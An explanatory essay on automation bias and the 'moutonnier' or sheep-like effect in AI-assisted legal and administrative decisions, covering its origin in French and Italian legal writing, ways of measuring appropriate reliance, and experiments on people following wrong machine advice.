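# Mechanical deference in AI-assisted decisions: the moutonnier effect, uncritical adherence and the loss of responsibility

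## What is the moutonnier effect, and where does the idea come from?

Mechanical deference means following a machine's output without checking whether it is right in the case at hand. Psychologists study it in people who work with automated systems. Lawyers became interested as courts and public offices began to give their staff computer-generated scores, rankings and draft decisions. French and Italian legal writers often call it the *effet moutonnier*, or sheep-like effect.

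In a typical case, an official in a benefits office opens a claim and sees a fraud-risk score of 8 out of 10, with a proposal to suspend payment. She reads the summary, sees nothing odd and signs. The decision is legally hers, but the file doesn't show how she reached it. She may have gone through the claimant's papers and reached the same conclusion herself, or she may have looked only at the score.

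### The basic terms

The score and the proposed suspension are both recommendations. A recommendation is any output (a score, ranking, classification, draft or proposed decision) that a machine shows to a person who formally decides. If the official had continued the payments, her decision would have been an override, a human decision that departs from the recommendation.

All this presupposes decision support, in which a person stands between the output and its effect, rather than full automation, in which nobody does. Simoncini (2019), in *L'algoritmo incostituzionale*, discusses an example of each. After a school reform of 2015, the Italian education ministry used a private company's software to assign teachers to posts and settle their transfer requests, and the program's output was the decision. In Wisconsin, a county court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision,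 citing among its reasons a high-risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The judge could defer to COMPAS because the sentence was still the judge's to pass, whereas the ministry's software left nobody a decision to make. The distinction is less sharp than it looks, though, because if an office's staff never override a support tool, its output settles every case just as it would under full automation, even though they still sign the decisions.

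Uncritical adherence is following a recommendation without checking whether it is right in the case at hand. The term describes how a person reached a result, whether or not the result is good. It applies to an official who blindly follows a correct score, but not to one who accepts a mistaken score after checking it carefully.

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for a closely related habit, that of relying on the machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Benisty (2021), in *Varia autour de Justice digitale*, quotes a definition that instead stresses the tendency to favour automatic suggestions and ignore contrary information even when it is correct. The habit produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when the official suspends the payment although the payslips in the file show that the claimant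 is entitled to it. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a forged document passes because the claim carried a low score. Omission errors are harder to catch because the official sees nothing on the screen to disagree with.

Agreeing with a machine is not a fault in itself. Casonato, a legal scholar at the University of Trento, is wary of algorithmic justice but reports, in *Intelligenza artificiale e giustizia* (2020), a retrospective study of more than 758,000 New York bail cases. The study found that an algorithm could have cut jailing by 41.9 percent without any rise in crime. If a tool is that good, a judge who overrides it out of habit does harm too. Psychologists call this failing algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better.

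### Where the word comes from

The French adjective *moutonnier*, from *mouton* (sheep), describes people who follow the flock. It entered the legal debate through discussion of "predictive justice", a loose and much-disputed label for software that estimates from past rulings how a court will probably decide a dispute. A French statute of October 2016 provided for the release of court decisions as open data, which was expected to give such software many more rulings to analyse, and jurists began to argue about how the software would affect judges.

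The worry behind the moutonnier effect was in circulation before the word *moutonnier* was applied to it. In November 2017, Bruno Pireyre of the Cour de cassation (France's highest court for civil and criminal matters) spoke about putting judgments online at a conference of French-speaking judicial councils. *Le service public de la justice face à la justice prédictive* (2020), a blog article from Predictice, a French company that sells predictive software, quotes his speech. He said some people would see the new access to judgments as a mental pressure on judges to rule as the majority does, at the expense of creativity and the law's natural evolution. He dismissed this fear because he thought it underrated judges, who learn independence from the start of their careers, and he asked how anyone could believe that judges become freer by not knowing what colleagues decide in similar cases.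 The quoted passage mentions imitation and conformist choices but does not use the word *moutonnier*. Its argument also suits Predictice's commercial interests.

*Justice digitale* appeared five months later, in 2018, written by Antoine Garapon, a magistrate and well-known writer on the courts, and Jean Lassègue, a philosopher at the French national research centre (CNRS). On page 239 of the French edition, in a sentence Casonato quotes in a footnote, Garapon and Lassègue use *effet moutonnier* for the way predictive justice pushes towards conformity and requires more independence of mind from judges who think they must go against the current. They add that these are simply the judges who want to do their job. Later Italian writers take the phrase from this book, though the adjective is common and others may have applied it to judges before.

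The sentence is more about the difficulty of dissent than the gullibility that the sheep might suggest. Garapon and Lassègue do not say that judges will come to believe whatever the software shows. But a judge who would once have decided a case on its merits, without thinking of it as dissent, now sees that most colleagues went the other way and needs some courage to do what used to be routine.

This rests on a particular view of law that not everybody shares. On Benisty's account of their book, Garapon and Lassègue hold that a rule is valuable partly because it can be suspended for higher reasons, so a wholly predictable law would be inhuman. Benisty agrees that human beings should do the judging but thinks that the two make too much of the judge's freedom. In the continental tradition, a judge mainly applies general rules, and wide freedom to depart from them exposes everyone to the caprice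 of a few. How bad the moutonnier effect looks depends a good deal on which view is right. Someone who values exceptions will think that a court system loses something essential as its results become more uniform, but a litigant who has just received half of what a neighbour got for the same injury may want more uniformity. Bertrand Louvel, then first president of the Cour de cassation, took the more favourable view. Predictice quotes him as saying that judges who can compare their analyses will decide within a wider collegiality.

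The phrase changed somewhat in Italian. Casonato renders it as *effetto pecorone*, or "sheep effect", and uses it for deference to the machine. Like many jurists, he rejects the robot judge and accepts software as an aid to a human one, but he worries that the aid may erode the judge's role. People widely and wrongly see the technology as neutral, objective and always exact. He writes that a judge may possibly, and perhaps probably, find it more prudent not to oppose the result, since opposing it means taking responsibility and giving careful reasons. The AI would then have "captured" the decision, case law would suffer from uncritical conformity, and the right to a human in the loop would protect nobody.

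In *Riserva di umanità, intelligenza artificiale e funzione giurisdizionale alla luce dell'IA Act*, an essay on the future of the Italian administrative courts, Gallone (2024) describes the moutonnier, or sheep-like, effect as a natural tendency to conform to the majority. In his example, a judge who learns from the software that 70 percent of colleagues would decide the case in a given way may fall in line without further thought, and so avoid the responsibility of an independent choice. Yet he introduces the effect as another name for automation bias, which he defines as uncritical reliance on the computed result.

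### Deference to the machine and conformity to colleagues

The phrase "moutonnier effect" therefore covers two kinds of following. In one, the person treats the machine as an authority. A COMPAS score is an estimate about the defendant and contains no information about how other judges have sentenced people like him, so a judge who follows it blindly is trusting the program or using it as cover. In the other, the machine only reports what other people have done. The 70 percent in Gallone's example is a fact about colleagues, and the pressure to conform comes from them. A printed table of past awards could create some of the same pressure.

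A score misleads when it is wrong about the claimant, so the official has to ask whether the data and the prediction fit that person. A tally of past rulings can mislead a judge even when it is accurate, because the earlier cases may have been different or the earlier judges mistaken. The judge therefore has to ask whether the old cases resemble the new one and what reasons colleagues gave.

Conformity also reinforces itself, unlike deference to a fixed score. Suppose 70 of 100 rulings favour employers. If the next hundred judges see that figure and all follow it, the total becomes 170 out of 200, or 85 percent, and the case for following looks stronger although nobody has examined the question afresh. Economists study such sequences as herding. The example is deliberately extreme, and in practice some judges would hold out, but the percentage can rise without all of them conforming. Casonato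 raises a legal version of this concern. Because the data in such a system all come from the past, a country without binding precedent could acquire it in practice, but without the tools common-law judges use to keep precedent flexible, such as distinguishing a case on its facts or overruling an old decision. He also cites a warning from Clementina Barbaro and Yannick Meneceur that a court deciding civil damages might stop reasoning about the individual loss and simply award the average of what other courts have given.

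Pireyre, however, argues that ignorance of what colleagues do is a poor foundation for independence, and he is surely right. But this leaves open whether knowing the majority view sways judges who would otherwise have decided differently, and on that he offers confidence in their training rather than evidence. Much may depend on what the software displays, since a judge who sees the minority's arguments has more to consider than one who sees only a percentage. Gallone himself favours limited use of AI on points of law, partly because it could map a court's precedents, including minority ones, and list the arguments for each.

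### Simoncini's practical force of the algorithm

Both Italian authors rely on an argument separate from the sheep metaphor, about what Andrea Simoncini, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Florence, calls the overwhelming "practical force of the algorithm". He developed the idea to attack the non-exclusivity principle, a legal safeguard under which a decision seriously affecting a person may not rest on an automated process alone. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had upheld the Loomis sentence on similar grounds, because the judge had other, independent reasons and the score had therefore not determined the outcome. Simoncini thinks such a safeguard is wholly ineffective.

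Simoncini argues that once an organisation introduces an automatic system into a human decision process, the system tends to capture the decision over the years. He attributes this to practical convenience. In his view, the system's scientific merit, predictive accuracy and technical reliability have nothing to do with it.

Agreeing with the output is convenient in two ways. It spares the decision-maker the work of examining the case and giving reasons, a serious burden for judges and officials who must justify what they decide. It also makes the decision seem scientific and neutral, which gives it an authority that Simoncini considers unfounded. He draws on nudge theory, which studies how the presentation of options steers people's choices, and its idea that a default option has an influence of its own. People remain free to reject the default, but doing so takes considerable effort and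 carries some risk. He mentions the risks someone takes by departing from a machine's assessment in medical diagnosis. Employers may also encourage agreement, since he notes that court administrations have promoted risk-assessment tools as a source of efficiency and reliability.

A person who wants to invoke the safeguard must also prove that the decision rested on the algorithm alone. Simoncini says this is very often a *probatio diabolica*, the lawyers' term for a fact that is next to impossible to prove, because the official can always reply that she consulted the output and then independently agreed with it. Unlike the other steps, this one explains why capture would go undetected more than why it would begin, although an official who knows that nobody can find her out has one less reason to be careful.

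This reasoning about incentives is persuasive, but Simoncini does not count overrides before and after an office adopted a tool, or compare offices. The Loomis case does not provide that evidence, because the sentencing court cited the defendant's history alongside the score, and a single sentencing decision cannot show what the judge would have done without the program. Simoncini also does not show that accuracy plays no part. If a tool is both convenient and accurate, either quality could explain a high rate of agreement. His claim about change over time is the easiest to test, because if he is right, overrides should become rarer over the years even where the tool does not improve.

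The opposite view is no better supported. Predictice concedes that systematic use of its kind of software will probably make rulings more uniform. It also concedes that a prediction can bring about what it predicts, but says that observers have seen this mostly in fully automated systems and that the many human interventions in a court make it less likely there. Its article gives no figures for this, and Simoncini disputes that human intervention offers such protection. The article does report that the courts of appeal at Douai and Rennes tried out predictive tools from April 2017. Opinions at the end were mixed, and some of the more reluctant participants found that the tools added nothing to their work. That admission is credible coming from a company in the business, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone who uses such software ends up following it. But Simoncini's claim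 concerns years of routine use, and a trial in two courts is weak evidence about that.

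## How can uncritical adherence be told apart from justified reliance?

An office can't tell uncritical adherence from justified reliance just by counting how often its officials override a tool. Suppose they agree with it in 95 percent of files, a rate at which Simoncini would suspect capture. If the tool is right 95 percent of the time, a perfectly careful official would agree with it at that rate, because she would override only its mistakes. A colleague who reads nothing could produce the same figure by overriding one file in twenty at random. To tell the two apart, someone has to know which recommendations were right.

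Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, find the same weakness in research. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the advice and eight reported how often people switched to it, but neither rate measures whether following the advice was justified.

### The four outcomes

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the official either follows or overrides it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) names the four results as follows.

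| | The official follows it | The official overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | Correct adherence: the decision is right | Wrong override: the official adds an error |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | Wrong adherence: the machine's error passes | Correct override: the official removes an error |

Wrong adherence includes both commission and omission errors.

Schoeffer and colleagues show that the same agreement rate can go with very different levels of accuracy. Suppose a machine is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person follows its recommendation seven times. If she overrides the three wrong recommendations, all ten of her decisions are right. If she instead overrides three correct ones, only four are right.

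### When checking helps and when it does harm

Checking can introduce errors, because people who look for mistakes sometimes see them in correct recommendations. If 100 of 1,000 files carry a wrong recommendation, an official who always agrees passes on 100 errors. A second official, who catches 60 percent of the wrong recommendations but mistakenly overturns 5 percent of the right ones, misses 40 errors and adds 45, for a total of 85. If a better tool is wrong in only 20 files and the second official checks exactly as before, she misses 8 errors and adds 49, for a total of 57, compared with 20 for the official who always agrees.

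| | Errors missed | Errors added | Total errors | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 wrong, always agrees** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| **100 wrong, checks** | 40 | 45 | 85 | 89.5% |
| **20 wrong, always agrees** | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| **20 wrong, checks** | 8 | 49 | 57 | 93.9% |

With the better tool, the conscientious official makes almost three times as many errors as the one who signs everything.

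The general rule needs three quantities. Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that the official catches, and f the share of right advice that she overturns. Someone who always agrees has an error rate of e. The checker's rate is e(1−d) + (1−e)f, which adds the errors she misses to the ones she creates. Checking therefore reduces errors only if

**e·d > (1−e)·f**

In words, correct overrides must outnumber wrong ones, a condition that Schoeffer and colleagues also derive. For the official in the example, the two are equal when the machine is wrong in about 7.7 percent of files. Her checking helps when the machine is wrong more often than that. If it is wrong less often, she would do better to sign. If she cannot tell good advice from bad at all, d equals f, and her overrides help only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. The rule assumes a yes-or-no decision.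 When there are several options, she may rightly reject the machine's answer and still pick another wrong one.

People can fail this test. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the machine was right about 67 percent of the time. On their figures for one group, participants caught roughly 13 percent of the machine's errors but overturned roughly 15 percent of its correct advice, so they would have been right more often if they had always agreed with it.

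The example assumes that the quality of checking stays the same as the tool improves, which is unlikely in practice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. So d may fall as tools get better. But f can fall too, and f matters more when the tool is accurate. If the official overturned only 1 percent of right recommendations, she would leave 8 + 10 = 18 errors with the better tool, slightly fewer than the colleague who always agrees.

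Rules that put a person in charge of the final decision generally assume that the condition holds. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policy documents and concluded that, according to most research, people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a tool. For that evidence, they could measure whether the condition holds.

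### When one kind of error is worse

So far every error has counted the same. But suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to suspend a benefit. An official who follows a wrong recommendation stops paying someone who is entitled to the benefit, while one who overturns a correct recommendation keeps paying someone who is ineligible.

With the better tool, checking spares 12 people a wrongful suspension but leads to 49 overpayments. If the office considers a wrongful suspension five times as bad as an overpayment, always agreeing causes 20 × 5 = 100 points of harm, and checking causes 8 × 5 + 49 = 89. Checking is then the better policy, although it produces nearly three times as many errors. It remains better as long as a wrongful suspension is considered at least a little over four times as bad as an overpayment.

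The weights can also make checking the worse choice. With the worse tool, an office that thought overpayments twice as bad as wrongful suspensions would count 40 + 90 = 130 points of harm for the checker and 100 for the colleague who always agrees. In general, checking is worthwhile if e·d·(harm of following wrong advice) exceeds (1−e)·f·(harm of overturning right advice). The calculation should also include staff time. An office can't get these weights from statistics, and if it has never discussed them, it can't say whether its officials defer too much.

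Schoeffer and colleagues suggest weighted scores that treat following wrong advice as worse than overriding right advice, or the reverse. These scores are easy to compute, but they weight the official's response to the advice. A wrongly suspended claimant suffers the same loss whether the mistake began with the machine or with the official, so in an office that handles mixed recommendations it is better to weight the final decisions.

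### Measuring what the advice changed

Even the four outcomes leave out something important. If an official follows a correct recommendation, she may have recognised that it was correct, or she may have reached the same answer before she saw it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice, then let them revise. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

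- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the machine's answer, among those where she was wrong at first and the machine was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share in which she kept her own answer, among those where she was right at first and the machine was wrong.

A perfect judge of advice would score 100 percent on both measures. Someone who always defers to the machine scores 100 percent on the first and 0 percent on the second.

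Schemmer and colleagues tried this on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers picked the reviews so that the machine's advice was correct half the time. Participants who saw only the advice scored 29.6 percent on relative AI reliance and 71.9 percent on relative self-reliance. The researchers conclude that these participants were good at resisting wrong advice but made too little use of correct advice.

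A self-reliance score of 71.9 percent means that participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time. They gave up a wrong answer for right advice 29.6 percent of the time. They switched almost equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, which suggests stubbornness more than discernment. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. That group switched to right advice in 38.9 percent of cases and to wrong advice in about 30.6 percent, so it showed some ability to tell them apart, though the improvement in AI reliance was only just statistically significant.

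Schemmer and colleagues then call reliance appropriate when the person and the machine together outperform either alone. Someone who always follows an excellent tool can never meet this standard, because she can only match the tool's performance. Yet they accept that if a tool's errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow whichever of the two does better on average. They intend their definition for tasks in which some of the errors can be spotted. An office would therefore need to know whether any of its tool's errors can be spotted before it blamed anyone for failing to check.

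Researchers disagree about whether to leave out cases where the person and the machine agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves them out, as Schemmer and colleagues do, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or on her own judgement. Raees and Papangelis describe two rival approaches that keep those cases. If the official's first answer, the advice and the final decision are all wrong, the case counts as over-reliance under the older approach and as "detrimental reliance" under the other, while Schemmer's measures exclude it. Ten of the 22 studies used the older approach and ten used Schemmer's, so rates of over-reliance from different studies may not be comparable.

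The method is also hard to use outside the laboratory. Officials don't usually write down an answer before they open the recommendation, and making them do so may change how they behave. In another experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, asking for a first answer brought the rate of agreement closer to the machine's accuracy but made the final decisions worse.

### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

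An official can go wrong by agreeing too much overall, or by agreeing about the right number of times but in the wrong files. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the machine's answer when it differs from her own:

γ = Pr(final decision = machine's answer | machine's answer ≠ own answer)

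Guo and colleagues then compare the real person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always makes the best choice between the person's own answer and the machine's. R is the ideal decision-maker's expected score, Rᵐ is the best score available to someone who must follow the machine exactly as often as the real person does, and B is the real person's score. The gap R − Rᵐ is the loss from following the machine too often or too rarely, and Rᵐ − B is the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the most that a perfect combination of person and machine could gain over the better of the two alone. Because the scores are payoffs, the same method works when some errors are worse than others.

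The 1,000 files illustrate a simplified version of the idea, which ignores first answers. The checking official overrode the worse tool 105 times. A perfect reviewer with the same number of overrides would have caught all 100 errors and spoiled five good recommendations. So only five of the official's 85 errors come from overriding too often, and the other 80 come from overriding the wrong files. For the colleague who always agrees, all 100 errors come from following the tool too often, because he never chooses which files to override.

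Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have helped little. The ideal in the main calculation is very generous, since it treats the outcomes in the data as if a person could have known them, but the conclusions held when Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more modest benchmark.

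More recent work supports treating over-reliance and appropriate reliance separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The paper warns against taking the higher score as proof that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. Conversely, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a literature review, describes a test of three interventions for users of language models. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

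A person can also outperform the machine by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that in their ten-decision example, a person who picked at random which seven recommendations to follow would beat the machine 18 percent of the time. The chance is about 31 percent if there are 100 decisions, the machine is right in 60 percent of them and the person follows it in 95. A short trial in which staff narrowly outperform their software is therefore weak evidence that they are checking its recommendations.

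### Evidence of scrutiny itself

All these measures concern results, but uncritical adherence is about how the person reached them, so someone has to look at the work to detect it.

Time per file is the easiest thing to record. An official who approves a forty-page file eleven seconds after opening it has not read it. Other times are harder to interpret, because an official who takes longer may have been doing something else, and an experienced one can deal with a simple claim quickly. It is more useful to compare her times across files. If she is examining them, she should take longer over the long or contradictory ones, and if her times hardly vary, she is probably reading only the summary.

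Claims about how quickly operators decide also need checking. According to early reports about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to generate suspected targets in Gaza, operators decided on strikes within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and say that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important decision came earlier, when commanders chose the threshold, and timing the operators would not have revealed it.

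A log of which documents the official opened is more informative. If the payslips that contradict a fraud score were in the file and she never opened them, her agreement cannot have rested on them. But people can open a document without reading it, and officials who know about the log may click through everything. The log also needs to separate the evidence people open from the AI's explanations of its reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report more. These are correlations, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence. The same research suggests that asking staff how much they trust a tool is a poor substitute for observing what they do, since the answers accounted for only about 18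 percent of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

The most direct test is to plant files whose recommendation the organisers know to be wrong and see what the official does. An official who catches 60 percent of errors would miss five in a row only about once in a hundred times, so a handful of planted files can reveal an official who checks nothing. The planted errors have to be detectable from the papers and about as hard to spot as real ones. The organisers also need files whose recommendation they know to be right, because an official who has been warned about the test could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

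## What do experiments show about when people follow wrong advice?

Experimenters can plant as many false recommendations as a test needs, while an office can slip only a few in among its real files. Psychologists, radiologists and political scientists have run such tests on students, doctors, army cadets, officials and the general public. Participants followed wrong advice at rates ranging from under a tenth to about two thirds. In several experiments, they also ignored a good deal of correct advice.

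### Errors that come with the aid

Much of the later work stems from an experiment with a simple flight simulator. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer monitoring their instruments with people who did not. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that displayed messages about these events and the action to take. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

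Of the 100 events, six came with no message and six with a wrong instruction. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a message, or 41 percent. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. Both groups had the same events and instruments, so the aid caused most of these omission errors. The aided students also carried out 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, although they could have detected every one by checking the gauges or the map. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

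In the 1999 paper, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.68, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused. The abstract says that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true for the events without a message but not for all 100 events together. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result reported in the abstract as a warning about cockpit design. Whether the aid would do more good than harm in a real cockpit depends on which events the crew would miss.

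The students underestimated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82 percent or slightly less both for announcing events and for giving correct instructions, when each figure was actually 94 percent. So it is hard to argue that they followed it because they overrated it. Students who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, as did those who believed that it made them more accurate. Those who thought it failed more often tended to make fewer errors. (Skitka states the opposite in one sentence of her report, but her correlations support this.) The students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may simply have been describing how they had just behaved.

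Working with a partner did not help either. In a second experiment, 48 pairs who flew together and shared responsibility for monitoring made about as many errors as 48 students who flew alone. People often put less effort into a shared task, and the second member of each pair also had multiplication problems to do.

### Whether experience helps

Doctors are a harder test than students in a simulated flight, who have little expertise for judging the machine's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The percentages below are the share of mammograms that the radiologists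 graded correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had practiced for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine, but their accuracy still fell steeply when the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was, and AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that they were also less confident in their own grades.

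All three groups also rejected almost a fifth of the correct suggestions. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have graded 28 of the last 40 images correctly, or 70 percent. At the reported rates, the inexperienced radiologists would have graded about 62 percent of those images correctly, the moderately experienced about 64 percent and the very experienced about 71 percent. Only the very experienced would have done better by using their own judgement than by copying, and only by about one percentage point.

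These percentages compare different mammograms, and the ones with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade. They do not show how the same radiologists would have graded the same images without suggestions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes that comparison for a different task. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) in 20 scans, reading each scan once with the AI's marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

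Expertise protected readers fully in one study and partly in the other. The groups in the aneurysm study were tiny, apparently three readers each, and that may explain the whole difference. But the tasks also differ. Some of the AI's false alarms were normal variations in the arteries, such as a harmless widening where a branch begins, and a specialist who has seen many of them has a definite reason to dismiss the mark. A BI-RADS grade is a point on a scale, and a reader who would have chosen the next grade up or down has less reason to reject the AI's grade.

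### The public and the cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, the political scientists Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a task taken from military work to a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a second opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could keep or change their first answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing.

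People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer on its advice. The predicted probability of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge overrate what they know. However, the differences are modest, and few people were at the top of the scale, with only 25 respondents answering both quiz questions on AI correctly.

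A bigger difficulty is that most of these results do not separate right advice from wrong. Respondents also had good reason to take a second opinion, since in practice rounds without time pressure they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. The study gives clearer evidence about who takes advice. Those who had failed every practice round changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, against 18 percent for those with perfect scores. Respondents did not prefer the AI in all conditions. They deferred more to the human analyst when the adviser was well tested and more to the AI when the adviser was not.

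Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also been to university. On the easier rounds, where the visible features settled the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. These percentages are low partly because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 percent of trials and the comparison group in 18.2 percent, according to the statistical model.

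Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made virtually no difference for the public. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the gap but say they cannot prove it. Cadets volunteered for the survey and took it three years after the public, by which time chatbots had become familiar. They also did much better in practice, getting 77 percent correct against the public's 52 percent. The gap remained after controlling for practice scores and knowledge of AI, neither of which independently predicted following wrong advice. That last result is hard to reconcile with the curve that Horowitz and Kahn had found.

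### Rejecting good advice

In the published figures, both groups were far more prone to the opposite error, rejecting correct AI advice. Cadets did so in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues count these rejections as algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine.

The rates for rejecting good advice are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people who each did five easy rounds, with AI advice in about 45 percent of them, would produce about 1,580 trials with advice, and the published total is 1,592. The total therefore seems to include nearly every easy trial with AI advice, even those where the person already agreed with it. Someone who gave the right answer, saw the AI confirm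 it and kept it would then count as having rejected good advice. The same error would make the rates for following wrong advice too low, because people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice could not switch to it. It would lower the public's rate more, since more of their first answers were likely to be wrong, so the gap between the groups may be wider than it looks.

Other studies also show aversion, beyond the evidence in this table. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), whose work brought the term "algorithm aversion" into common use, found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still the better forecaster. People forgive the same mistake more readily in a human adviser. Wrongly rejecting a system's output can be as deadly as deferring to it. The American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and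 colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode that identification under extreme stress.

Experiments on criminal justice have had similar results. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews experiments in which people predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In one, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's. In another, by Green and Chen, algorithmic advice made people more accurate, but they still did considerably worse than the algorithm alone because they didn't always follow it. Among high-risk defendants, the advice also affected black and white defendants differently, so a gain in average accuracy can hide a change in which defendants the errors affect.

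### Advice that fits what people already believe

People may also show selective adherence, accepting a machine's advice when it fits a prior belief or stereotype and discounting it when it does not, regardless of its accuracy. An overall agreement rate can hide this. Suppose a tool proposes to suspend 100 benefit claims, half of them made by members of an ethnic minority, and the official agrees in 45 of the minority cases and 25 of the others. If the recommendations were equally sound in both groups, she has used her discretion to treat minority claimants more harshly, although her overall agreement rate of 70 percent suggests that she is thinking for herself.

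Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision-making* (2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence in the case. The first two experiments involved roughly 600 and 900 members of the public, and the third more than 1,300 civil servants. None of the experiments found that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, regardless of its source.

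The civil servants did not show that pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made Dutch officials more cautious. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, and it is equally possible that officials differ from the public or that the earlier result was due to chance. The experiments are evidence against the idea that people defer more to algorithms than to experts, but they do not rule out uncritical adherence, because people may defer too much to both.

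Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive-policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations of the system's reasoning made no difference to their trust. This is somewhat reassuring about blind obedience. But an officer who accepts only advice he already agrees with will also reject advice that correctly contradicts him, so a tool can't do much to remove his biases.

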